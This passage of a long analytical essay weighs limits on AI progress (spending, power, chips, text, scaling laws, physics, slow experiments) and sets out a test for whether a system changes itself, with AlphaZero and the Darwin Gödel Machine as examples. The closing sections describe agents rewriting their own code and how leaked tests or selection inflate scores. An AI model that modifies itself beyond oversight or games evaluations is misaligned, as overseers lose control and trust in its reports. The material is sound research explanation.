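Alexander describes the rule as holding "on average", but for the geyser he gives a median prediction, and the choice between mean and median affects the result. Suppose the chance of survival follows a Pareto distribution, (t/(t + s))^a. The rule above has a = 1. For the mean to equal seven further years, a has to be 2, which raises the chance that the trend ends within two years to 40% and lowers the median to about three years. Alexander mentions the Pareto assumption but admits that he doesn't know what it means for AI.

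### Objections to the rule

The result depends heavily on the start date. Alexander offers 2019, but also says that AI has been improving dramatically since at least GPT-1, which he dates to 2017. Other dates are just as defensible:

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance that it ends within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton's contest win, 2012 | 14 years | 13% |
| GPT-1, by Alexander's date | 9 years | 18% |
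| Scaling era, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| First reasoning model, September 2024 | 20 months | 55% |

The last row may be the right one by Alexander's own wording. In the geyser passage, he counts from the last time the trend changed shape, and Epoch AI found that progress on three of its four measures sped up when reasoning models arrived. But a change of shape can be either a speedup or a slowdown, so the 55% would include another acceleration.

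The start date also matters for claims that AI will reach a specific level. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it takes about 15 months to grow from 12 hours to a working month, about 167 hours. Under the rule, the trend has an 85% chance of lasting that long if it began in 2019, and a 57% chance if it began in September 2024.

Another objection is that people rarely pick a trend at a random moment. They tend to argue about one after it has become famous, which may be late in its life. If they always did so in the last third of its life, f would lie between two thirds and 1, and the chance of the seven-year trend ending within two years would be 67% instead of 22%. If they always did so in the first half, the chance would be zero. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for AI.

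The rule also treats age only as a sign of durability, which makes sense for a geyser but less for growth that uses up a resource. Bacteria that have half filled their flask can double only once more, however long they have been growing. AI developers also need more inputs every year. If laboratories keep quadrupling their computing capacity every year, as Suleyman says they do, another seven years would require about 16,000 times today's capacity.

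Alexander argues that critics who expect AI to level off before some alarming level should offer a model of the process if they claim to understand it. The model should include projections for data centres and algorithms, and they should explain where it departs from existing models such as the AI Futures Timeline Model. If they don't claim to understand the process, they should say why they reject the default. This is a fair demand, and critics can't meet it just by saying that all exponentials end. Those who argue that inputs will run short can meet it once someone works out which input will run short and when.

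The same demand applies to people who say that AI has no ceiling. Under the rule, the chance that the trend will still be going after s more years is 7/(7 + s), which approaches zero as s grows. Someone who considers AI progress a complete mystery and applies the rule consistently should expect the trend to last several more years and be certain that it will eventually end.

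## Limits that could stop AI progress, and how far off they are

An argument about AI's ceiling is more useful if it names a specific limit, the level at which that limit takes effect, and roughly when AI will reach it. Most proposed limits are on inputs such as money and chips, and exponential growth makes it fairly easy to estimate when AI will reach those.

### From distance to time

A limit 1,000 times above today's level is about ten doublings away, because 2^10 is 1,024. At four months a doubling, that takes 40 months. In general, a quantity that multiplies by g every year reaches a limit F times above its present level in

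ln F / ln g years

The table applies this to METR's recent doubling time and to three growth rates from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), last updated on 5 November.

| What grows | Growth per year | Years to 10× | Years to 1,000× | Years to 1,000,000× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon, doubling every 4 months | 8× | 1.1 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Computing power used to train a leading model | 5× | 1.4 | 4.3 | 8.6 |
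| Computing power of new AI chips sold | 2.5× | 2.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 5.8 | 17 | 35 |

Even a rough estimate of a limit helps predict when fast growth would reach it. If training compute (the number of calculations used to train a model) grows fivefold a year, a tenfold error in the estimated limit moves the predicted date by only 17 months. The same error would move the date by years if growth were slow.

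Many limits also rise over time, in which case F shrinks by the ratio of the two growth rates. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, a leading training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power. The computing power used in such runs was growing 4–5 times a year and the installed total 2.3 times, so that share was roughly doubling every year. At that rate it would reach 100% in a little over five years, but the trend has to break before then because developers have to share the chips.

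### Money

Spending on AI chips and data centres will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That is almost 1% of world output, and it takes up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the construction.

Leading AI developers can increase their computing power faster than the world total for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the chip supply does.

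Chips give 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year, so to keep quadrupling the supply of computing power annually, the industry would have to spend 2.7 times as much every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, annual spending would exceed today's world output in less than five years. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, which puts the growth at fourfold a year. Three more years of that growth would take Anthropic's spending to about $2.6 trillion a year.

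Spending could grow past this limit if AI earned enough to pay for it. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which makes another year or two of spending growth more plausible. But for spending to keep more than doubling, AI would have to make the whole economy grow much faster than it ever has.

### When spending stops rising

In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, estimates how the computing power used to train AI will grow. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips. The training site planned for Abilene, Texas, in 2026 would have 400,000–500,000 newer chips and about 160 times the computing power, a rise of 3.55 times a year. Most of that growth comes from bigger budgets, because the computing power a dollar buys rises only about 1.4 times a year.

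On that trend, a training system would cost about $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov calls borderline plausible. It would cost $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. If budgets stop rising, growth falls to 1.4 times a year. Training systems would have scaled about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

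The date depends on how fast chips improve. At Epoch's newer figure of 1.49 times a year, the second 2,000-fold increase takes 19 years instead of 22. One commenter expected factories to keep adding capacity even with flat investment and put the combined growth at 1.56 times a year, which gives 17 years. Nvidia could also cut its profit margins, but Nesov calculates that this would save less than three years, and only once. Even with these corrections, growth would be slower than it is now.

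Better algorithms might keep AI progress going, but Nesov doubts that their gains compound over many years the way gains from cheaper chips do. He compares them to a farm that grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next and ten times as many pears the year after. The farm doesn't end up with a thousand times as much fruit. Another commenter replied that most of the big improvements, such as the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), have kept helping as models grew. That seems right about the best-known improvements, though nobody has shown what share of all algorithmic progress they make up.

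Nesov expects progress to slow rather than stop. Like Altman, he thinks progress follows the logarithm of resources, so slower exponential growth in computing power gives slower linear progress. In late 2026, he estimated in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that the largest practical models grew tenfold in total weights between 2025 and 2026, and that the next tenfold increase will take two years and the one after that four. If each tenfold increase brings roughly the same visible improvement, AI will still be improving in 2032, but at perhaps a quarter of its 2025–2026 pace.

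### Electricity and chips

The best-known estimate for electricity is in Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, from 2024. It starts from Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips with a 27-megawatt power supply. The trend pointed to a training run 5,000 times as large by 2030. Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to halve the energy per operation, and training to last three times as long. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts. The 2025 report raised this to about 10 gigawatts.

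The largest AI sites are approaching one gigawatt, and the record for power use at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At that rate, the largest site would reach ten gigawatts in mid-2029, after 3.3 more doublings. If the doubling continued for about seven and a half years, a single site would use as much electricity as the whole United States generated on average in 2023.

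Developers can get round a shortage of power by spreading one training run over many sites. Epoch AI has sketched a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen. They can also build gas turbines or solar farms with batteries next to the data centre. The equipment to power the chips would cost only about 40% as much as the chips themselves, so a company that can afford the chips can probably afford the electricity. For these reasons, Epoch's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) calls the power shortage overstated. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) describes energy as the bottleneck, but attributes this to the difficulty of getting electricity to data centres rather than to a national shortage. Both accounts treat power more as a cause of delay than as a ceiling.

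A shortage of chips takes longer to fix. In 2024 Epoch estimated that a single training run could use the equivalent of 100 million H100s by 2030, with a range from 20 to 400 million. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million. If one developer can gather a quarter of the world's stock, that stock must reach 400 million for the developer to have 100 million. At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, this would take a little over three years, so the central forecast is roughly on course.

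The supply of AI chips is limited by how fast factories can expand. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, said in January that it would spend up to $56 billion on expansion this year. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that its customers still want more. Epoch estimates that upgrading a chip factory takes about two years and building a new one takes four to five.

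Running AI models for users takes the same chips as training new ones. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run models grows 3.4 times a year while demand for their output grows about tenfold, though it stresses how uncertain the demand figure is. At those rates, even a tenfold surplus of capacity would last only about two years. A shortage would raise prices and push ordinary users towards smaller models. It would also make it more expensive to set chips aside for training, though it wouldn't make the best model less capable.

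### Human text and its substitutes

People have written a finite amount of public text, which *AI in 2030* estimates at between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens. Meta trained one of its Llama 4 models on 40 trillion tokens in 2025, and training sets had been growing 2.7 times a year. At that rate, a training set would reach the low estimate in 11 months, in early 2026, and the high one in 39 months, in mid-2028. The tenfold uncertainty about the amount of text therefore shifts the date by a little over two years. An earlier Epoch forecast, which Fortune (2024) reported, gave a wider range, from 2026 to 2032.

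Many developers now build mixture-of-experts models, which activate only a small part of their weights for each token. These models need less computation to reach the same quality, but more training text. Nesov calculates that a very sparse model on the scale of the Abilene site would ideally train on 400 trillion tokens, and one on a $140 billion system on 1,400 trillion. Developers can repeat text about five times with little loss, and up to 15 times with some benefit. Repeating 100 trillion good tokens 14 times would provide the 1,400 trillion, but Nesov doubts that it would work well.

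Images, audio and video might increase the supply of training data tenfold, if training on them improves the abilities people want. Synthetic data, which AI models generate, could add far more. Developers give a model problems whose answers a program can check, let it try many times, and train it on the attempts that succeed. During training, DeepSeek's R1 model generated trillions of tokens of reasoning from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems.

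It is still disputed whether this creates new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. In experiments by Yue and colleagues, which Nesov cites, reasoning models beat the base models they came from when each had a few attempts at a problem. With more attempts, between 8 and 400 depending on the test, the base models overtook them. That suggests the base models could already solve the problems and training had only taught them to do so in fewer attempts. The experiments used 2025 methods and modest amounts of training. OpenAI has since said its models solved a famous open problem about the equations of fluid flow, which is hard to reconcile with a tight limit of this kind. But we can't tell from that result how much of the ability came from synthetic data.

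The Epoch Capabilities Index has kept rising by about 14 points a year. If a shortage of human text were already limiting progress, the best models should be improving more slowly by now. The substitutes for human text seem to be working so far, at least for the abilities the index measures. They are weakest for work that depends on judgment.

### Time to build and time to train

Some delays remain even for a company with unlimited money. Training adjusts a model's weights one batch of text at a time, and each step must wait for the one before. Developers can process more text per step by adding chips, but beyond a certain batch size, the extra text improves each step by less and less. Larger models therefore need more consecutive steps, and signals take time to pass through the network and between chips. Epoch estimated in 2024 that these delays would limit a training run of up to nine months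 to somewhere between 3×10^30 and 10^32 operations.

Nesov puts the leading models of 2026 at about 10^27 operations. With growth of five times a year from there, Epoch's limits convert as follows:

| Constraint | Largest training run it allows, in operations | Years away at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity in the US | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 | 1.9 to 4.7 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5×10^30 | 2.9 to 5.3 |
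| Data of all kinds | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 | 2.5 to 7.6 |
| Delays within training | 3×10^30 to 10^32 | 5.0 to 7.2 |

The highest limit in the table is 10,000 times the lowest, yet all of them are two to eight years away. The first three rows are estimates of what will be available by 2030, and supplies would keep growing after that, so the later dates are probably too early.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued in 2025 that every tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the time between planning a system and using it. A company can rent a few hundred chips at once and buy tens of thousands in about six months, but a very large data centre takes years to build. Investors also want to see returns from one stage before they pay for the next, which adds to the delay. Epoch thought this could delay a trillion-dollar cluster from 2030 to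 about 2035. With fewer chips for experiments, researchers would also find new methods more slowly.

That slowdown has not appeared in the spending figures. When Epoch made the forecast, it estimated that OpenAI's compute spending was growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year. In November 2026, its estimate was a factor of three. Companies may be paying in advance for sites that will open years later, in which case the delay would appear first in the number of working chips.

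A slowdown in the growth of computing power would take time to show in AI progress. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guessed that if growth dropped sharply by 2029, progress would not look much slower until 2031 or 2032, because researchers take a while to learn to use the computing power they already have.

### Scaling laws and the irreducible term

The inputs matter because of scaling laws, which relate them to a model's prediction error. Researchers call this error the loss. At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the loss there is −ln p, and researchers average this over a large amount of text that the model has not seen. As training compute C increases, the average follows a curve of roughly this form:

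L(C) = E + a / C^b

The second term shrinks towards zero as compute grows. The first term, E, is the irreducible loss, which remains because the text itself is partly unpredictable. For example, even a perfect reader can only guess the word that follows "My sister's name is".

Suppose E is 1.7, the reducible part starts at 0.3, and b is 0.15, which are round numbers close to published fits. Multiplying compute by 100 then divides the reducible part by 100^0.15, which is almost exactly 2. The last column shows e^(−L), the typical probability that the model gives to the right token.

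| Compute, relative to the start | Reducible loss | Total loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 2.000 | 13.5% |
| 100 | 0.150 | 1.850 | 15.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.075 | 1.775 | 16.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.038 | 1.738 | 17.6% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.700 | 18.3% |

The first hundredfold increase in training compute lowers the loss by 0.15, and the next lowers it by only 0.075. Each takes just under three years if compute keeps growing fivefold a year, or 11 to 12 years if it grows only as fast as chips get cheaper.

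A commenter on Nesov's post wondered why any returns should be left after trillions of tokens. Another gave what he called the standard answer, that the world contains a huge number of rare things. A model that reliably handles things that appear once in a hundred billion tokens is still unreliable on those that appear once in a trillion. The formula also assumes that new text is of the same kind as the old. If developers used their best text first, the real returns could be worse than the formula predicts.

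### Why a floor on error is not a ceiling on ability

A model can still get much better at hard reasoning while its loss flattens towards 1.7, which looks like the ceiling sceptics expect. The loss is an average over all tokens, and the few that matter most hardly affect it. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the decisive step of a hard argument, and a better model raises its probability from 1% to 90%. This lowers the average loss by only ln(90)/10,000, or 0.00045, which is too little to see in the table above.

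Small improvements in accuracy also make a large difference on long tasks. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the work, it has an even chance of finishing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing 693. As the error per step approaches zero, the length of task it can complete at those odds grows without limit.

Predicting human writing perfectly would also take more than human ability. Suppose a web page shows a very large number followed by its two prime factors. The irreducible loss on the factors is almost zero, because the number determines them, but a model can predict them only if it can factorise the number, which no person could do in the time it takes to read the line. Similarly, a paper's conclusion may rest on ten years of experiments, and a model that predicted it well from the introduction would have remarkable scientific ability.

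Developers can also train a system to succeed at a task instead of imitating human examples. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, learned by playing against itself, so its strength wasn't limited by how well it could predict human moves. The formula predicts only the loss, so it implies neither a ceiling on useful ability nor endless growth. Tests of actual work are needed to measure how much each reduction in loss improves useful ability.

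### Limits that no engineer can remove

Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3×10^−21 joules. An H100 uses about 7×10^−13 joules per operation. Even if every operation erased a thousand bits, the chip would use about 240,000 times the minimum energy. Efficiency has been improving by about 40% a year, and at that rate chips would reach that minimum in about 37 years. Existing approaches to making chips may reach their limits earlier. *AI in 2030* cites a theoretical analysis that leaves room for at least another 50-fold improvement in AI hardware. A 50-fold gain would take just under 12 years at the same rate.

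The total supply of energy sets another limit. AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If that doubled every year, it would equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in about 22 years and the entire output of the Sun in about 54. AI's power use will therefore certainly stop growing exponentially within the lifetime of people now alive, but the physical limit is millions of times higher than today's level.

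Some problems stay hard however fast the hardware is. Take a puzzle made of yes-or-no choices, where the only known method is to try every combination. Each extra choice doubles the work, so a computer 1,000 times as powerful can handle only about ten more choices. Mathematicians have proved that the work must grow exponentially for some problems, such as finding the best move in chess on boards of unlimited size. Most experts believe the same is true of many practical problems, such as scheduling, but nobody has proved it. Where the work does grow exponentially, no computer can solve every large case exactly, but programs can still find very good answers, or exact answers to most of the cases that come up, which is how solvers became so useful in industry.

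Turing's theorem about whether programs ever stop has a similar scope. It also implies that no AI could have a general method for checking what any possible program will do, including any possible successor to itself. An AI could still check particular programs, or build only the kinds it knows how to check, as human programmers have always done.

Chaos limits prediction because small measurement errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system. If an error doubles every two days, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times as accurately allows for about ten more doublings, which adds about 20 days of useful forecast. In the real atmosphere the smallest errors grow faster than that, and meteorologists generally put the limit for day-to-day weather forecasts at around two weeks. No intelligence can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon next year. An AI can still forecast the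 climate, which is an average, and control an unstable system by correcting it often, as a cyclist does to stay upright.

None of these limits puts the ceiling near human level, because human brains are subject to all of them. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. People can't solve exponentially hard puzzles exactly, decide every question about programs, or forecast next year's weather either. A limit that stopped machines short of human ability would have to apply to machines but not to brains, and no such limit is known in physics or mathematics. It is still unclear how far above human level the ceiling is on any given task, and in weather forecasting it may be quite close to what meteorologists already achieve.

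### Slow feedback from the physical world

Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, argues in The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) that intelligence is powerful where feedback is fast and clear, as in mathematics and coding, and worth much less elsewhere. Curing cancer, for example, requires experiments on living bodies that take years to respond. He adds that Los Alamos, where the physicists worked, accounted for only 4% of the cost of the Manhattan Project, while the plants that made uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. Robert Oppenheimer told Congress that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb."

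Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that Mukunda also mentions, gives the argument a formula. If a fraction s of a project's time is waiting that nobody can shorten, and AI makes the rest k times as fast, then the whole project speeds up by

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

If a fraction s of the time a process takes can't be shortened, the whole process can't become more than 1/s times as fast, however much the rest speeds up. If 60% of the time it takes to develop a drug is unavoidable waiting, infinitely fast thinking makes the process only about 1.7 times as fast. Amodei has predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. That tenfold speedup is possible only if unavoidable waiting takes up at most 10% of the time.

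The best reply is that intelligence can reduce how much waiting a project needs. Suppose researchers test drugs one at a time, each trial takes three years, and the tenth drug works. The search takes 30 years. If AI chooses candidates well enough that the second drug works, the search takes six years, even though each trial still takes three. With enough money, they could test all ten at once and finish in three years. Mukunda accepts that intelligence might improve the "hit rate", but he treats this as a minor qualification. In a field where most attempts fail, it could be the larger effect.

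The reply doesn't work in every field. Amodei himself has pointed out that particle physicists have plenty of theories but lack the accelerator data to choose between them, and more thought can't replace an accelerator that takes decades to build. In medicine, *AI in 2030* notes that under present rules any drug approved by 2030 is already in development, and it forecasts less progress in physical research than in digital research. Slow feedback therefore limits the speed of progress, by different amounts in different fields. It would be a ceiling only where the experiment is impossible, since a slow experiment eventually gives a result. The Los Alamos figures show that thinking was a small part of the cost, but it was still essential, because the plants would have been useless without a design for the bomb.

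### Which limit comes first

Money will probably limit AI progress first, because nearly all the ways around shortages of power, chips and data require more money. This would slow improvement rather than stop it. The estimates below of how far off each limit is assume that present growth rates continue until that limit is reached.

| Limit | Hard or movable | Estimated distance | What would show it binding |
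|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Movable while AI revenue grows; hard at the size of the economy | 2 to 5 years | Budgets level off and training compute grows by about 1.5 times a year instead of 5 |
| Electricity | Movable, with 2 to 5 years' notice | 2 to 5 years | Finished chips stand idle for lack of a power connection |
| Chips | Movable, but a new factory takes 4 to 5 years | 3 to 5 years | Chip rental prices keep rising while developers delay training runs |
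| Human-written text | Hard, but with substitutes | Between now and 2032 | Models keep improving at tasks a program can check and stall at the rest |
| Delays within training | Partly movable, with new chip networks or training methods | 5 to 7 years | Adding chips no longer shortens a training run |
| Irreducible loss | Hard for a given kind of text | Never quite reached; each 100-fold increase in compute halves the gap | Loss stops falling; only tests of real work can show whether ability has stopped too |
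| Energy per operation | Hard | 12 years or more for chips, about 37 to the physical floor | Operations per joule stop improving from one chip generation to the next |
| Complexity and undecidability | Hard | Already binding on some problems | A proof that no method can do better |
| Chaos | Hard | About two weeks ahead for daily weather | Better measurements no longer extend the forecast |
| Slow experiments | Partly movable, by choosing better experiments or running more at once | Already binding in medicine and particle physics | AI proposes many more candidates, but no more of them become working treatments each year |

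## How to test whether a system is fixed or changes itself

Both old software and AI can be either fixed or self-changing, though the no-ceiling argument treats old software as fixed and AI as self-improving. Arthur Samuel's draughts program was learning from its own games in the 1950s, while *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) notes that most of today's AI systems stay the same after deployment. Running a fixed tool never changes how it will perform later. A self-changing system lastingly alters its memory, code, weights or successor as it runs. Five questions help to tell which kind a given system is.

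### Five questions

1. What can change? Possibly nothing, or only the current session. Beyond the session, a system may alter its stored memory, its code and tools, its weights, or a successor that replaces it.
2. Who makes the change? It may be the system, its engineers, its users or some mixture. If a program picks its own training examples but an engineer decides which result to release, both belong in the answer.
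3. Does the change survive a reset? A reset here means ending the session and restarting the program from its saved files.
4. Do scores on unseen tasks rise without outside human work? A system that has stored the answers to old tasks will do better only on those. Outside work includes labelling examples, writing new instructions and choosing which version to keep.
5. Does one gain make the next easier? A system may get better at its job without getting any better at improving itself.

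Questions 1 to 3 establish whether a system changes itself, which it can do without improving. Question 4 is about improvement, and question 5 about whether the improvement compounds. Suppose each round of self-improvement brings r times the gain of the round before, starting with a gain of g. If r is below 1, the total never exceeds g/(1 − r). With a first gain of 8 points and r at one half, the gains run 8, 4, 2, 1 and so on, and never add up to more than 16. Such a system improves in every round and still has a ceiling. (Log-odds are a better scale than percentages for estimating r.)

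Whether a system counts as self-changing depends on where we draw its boundary. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) separates a system's state, which it can alter, from the resources it only uses, such as a language model that someone else runs. If we count a software company's engineers as part of the spreadsheet program they maintain, that program is self-changing too. Anyone comparing AI with older tools should draw the boundary in the same place for both.

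### Sessions, notes and weights

Language models can learn within a session even though their weights are frozen. Many do this by using the earlier text directly. Others update a compact memory after every token. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) describes several designs in which this memory changes while the pretrained weights stay fixed. In both cases, the model loses what it learned when the session ends, unless the software around it saves notes.

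Saved notes change what the model reads at the start of a task but not its weights, so a person can inspect the notes, delete them or copy them to another machine. The notes help only if the software retrieves the right one and the model interprets it correctly.

Continual learning is research on updating a model as the world changes, usually by changing its weights, without losing what it knew before. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tests this by training a model on 20 facts, one after another, and asking new questions about the facts so far after each update. The original model gets the same questions with the relevant fact in its prompt. If the original answers correctly and the updated model doesn't, the problem lies in storing the fact, because the model was able to answer the question when given the fact.

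### The test, step by step

1. Pin the version. Write down the exact model, code and settings. A tester who has the files can also compute a checksum, a short fingerprint that will differ if anyone alters them.
2. Clear the stored memory and make two identical copies, one to work and one to sit idle.
3. Fix the computing budget for each task, including the number of attempts and the number of tokens per answer.
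4. Give the working copy a set of unseen tasks and record its score. Then restore it, so that it keeps nothing from the test.
5. Let it operate for a set period on other tasks of the same kind, and log everything people do to help.
6. Repeat the test on the working copy with what it has stored, again with the stored material removed, and once more on the idle copy.

Suppose the first score was 50%. The later scores then point to different explanations:

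| With what it stored | Stored material removed | Idle copy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | A fixed tool, or one that changed without improving |
| 58% | 50% | 50% | It learned, and the gain is in the stored material |
| 58% | 58% | 50% | The gain is somewhere the tester didn't clear, such as the code or weights |
| 58% | 58% | 58% | The vendor changed both copies |
| 44% | 50% | 50% | It stored something harmful |

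Chance can easily produce differences of this size. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, reduce the noise with a paired test, in which the old and new versions answer the same problems with the same random seeds. For each of m problems, let dᵢ be the new version's score minus the old one's. The estimated gain is the average of these differences, and its standard error is

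√( Σ(dᵢ − average)² / (m(m − 1)) )

Suppose a system attempts the same 200 tasks once before and once after operating, and the second time it solves 30 that it had failed but fails 18 that it had solved. That is a net gain of 6 percentage points with a standard error of 3.4, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 13 and includes zero. With 1,000 tasks and the same proportions, the interval would run from 3 to 9.

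### What can pass for learning

A vendor can replace the model behind an online service without changing its name. A user who sees better answers in June than in May may then think the system learned from her, when engineers changed it. Comparison with an idle copy can reveal this, because the copy would improve too. Some vendors also sell dated versions that they promise not to alter.

Leaked test items are harder to catch. If the tasks or their answers were on the internet before training, or appeared in feedback during the operating period, the system may score higher because it remembers them. The safest remedy is to test on tasks that neither the system nor its developers can see. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes AIDE², a self-rewriting system that accepts a change to itself only after such a hidden evaluation.

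Picking the best of many versions also inflates scores. If 80 identical agents each have a 30% chance of solving any given task, and their results are independent, the best score on a 50-task test will typically be about 46%. On a fresh set of tasks, the agent with that score would get around 30%.

Extra computing time can look like learning too. A system that solves 30% of tasks in one attempt would solve about 66% in three, if the attempts were independent and it could always recognise a correct answer. Real attempts tend to succeed or fail together, so the actual gain is smaller. A system that learns to try three times has still learned something useful, but each task now takes three times as much computing time. In a fair comparison, the old version also gets three attempts.

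### From a calculator to an agent with notes

A pocket calculator with a memory key is still a fixed tool. It can store a number, perhaps even while switched off, but the stored number doesn't make the next multiplication faster or more accurate.

A spam filter is less clear-cut. Suppose engineers collect the messages that users report and release a retrained filter every month. Each version is fixed, because it treats the same message the same way until the next release, and the product improves because people work on it. If the company automates the retraining and runs it every night, the filter becomes a self-changing system, though it still depends on people outside the system to label messages by reporting them. Its score may not rise even if it learns every night, because spammers change their methods too. To detect the learning, the tester has to run last month's version on this month's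 mail and compare its score with the current version's.

A language model with frozen weights is a fixed tool, because it keeps nothing it learns in a conversation after the conversation ends. The developer may train the next model on those conversations, but then the developer is changing a different model.

An agent that keeps notes is a self-changing system, even though its model stays frozen. Suppose a coding agent finds that a company's test program crashes without a particular setting and writes this down. In its next session, the agent avoids the crash. A good way to check that the notes caused the improvement is to copy them to a fresh agent, which should show the whole gain. A wrong note will do damage every time the agent reads it. How much the notes help with unseen tasks depends on what they contain, since a note about one company's test program is no use at another company.

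### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, is the clearest case of a program improving through its own operation. It starts with random weights and the rules of the game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learns.

For any position, a neural network gives a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the result, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. A search then explores continuations, guided by the network, and arrives at move probabilities π that are usually better than p. AlphaZero plays both sides with the help of this search until the game ends with a result z. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce

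(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The squared term pulls the estimate towards the actual result. The term with π pulls the network's first guesses towards the conclusions of the search. The last term keeps the weights small. The improved network guides better searches, which provide better examples for the next training round.

DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors to generate games and 64 to train the network. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours, 300,000 steps into its 700,000 steps of training. It won 28 games of the final 100-game match against Stockfish and drew the other 72. That is a score of 64%, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. So AlphaZero gained about 100 points on Stockfish over the last 400,000 steps, if we ignore that the match allowed more time per move than the tests during training.

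AlphaZero's chess rating was nearly flat by the end of training. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws between strong players exaggerate the slowdown. Perfect play is also a real ceiling, though *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the number of possible chess positions as about 10^47, far too many to check.

During training, AlphaZero was a self-changing system that improved without human games or labels. People wrote the learning algorithm, chose the network's design and supplied the game rules, and AlphaZero changed none of these. Once DeepMind stopped the training, AlphaZero became a fixed tool and learned nothing from its 100 games against Stockfish.

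### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore replace proof with testing. Their system (DGM) starts with one coding agent, which consists of a frozen language model, some code around it, and two tools for running commands and editing files. It then repeats this cycle:

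1. A fixed rule picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. Higher scores raise an agent's chances, and each working offspring lowers them. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5, which falls to 0.1 after four offspring.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task on which the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
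3. The parent edits its own code to make that improvement, which produces a child.
4. The child takes a coding test. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 cycles, which took about two weeks, the score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, it rose from 14% to 38%. Zhang's team also ran versions with parts of the method removed:

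| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Only the best agent so far may be a parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive; each agent edits the latest version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version in which the starting agent makes all the edits is the most useful comparison for question 5. It reached 39% on SWE-bench, so 19 of the 30 points of improvement didn't require a self-improving editor. The other 11 points suggest that better agents also made better edits. So does the share of new agents that could still edit code, which was 51% in the full DGM and 33% with the starting agent as editor. With a fixed editor, the gains soon tapered off. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the full system would keep improving in a longer run.

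Several of the misleading effects apply here. The DGM's discoveries included making several attempts at a task and using a model to choose the best, so part of the gain comes from extra computing. The suggestions from o1 drew on SWE-bench's private tests, which the agents did not see while solving tasks. The researchers looked through the edits and found no stored answers. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also doubled the starting agent's score on Polyglot, from 14.2% to 28.9%, which leaked answers are very unlikely to explain. The evidence of selection is clearer, since the best agent scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used to choose it but 30.7% on the full test, which cuts the gain from 24 points to 16.5.

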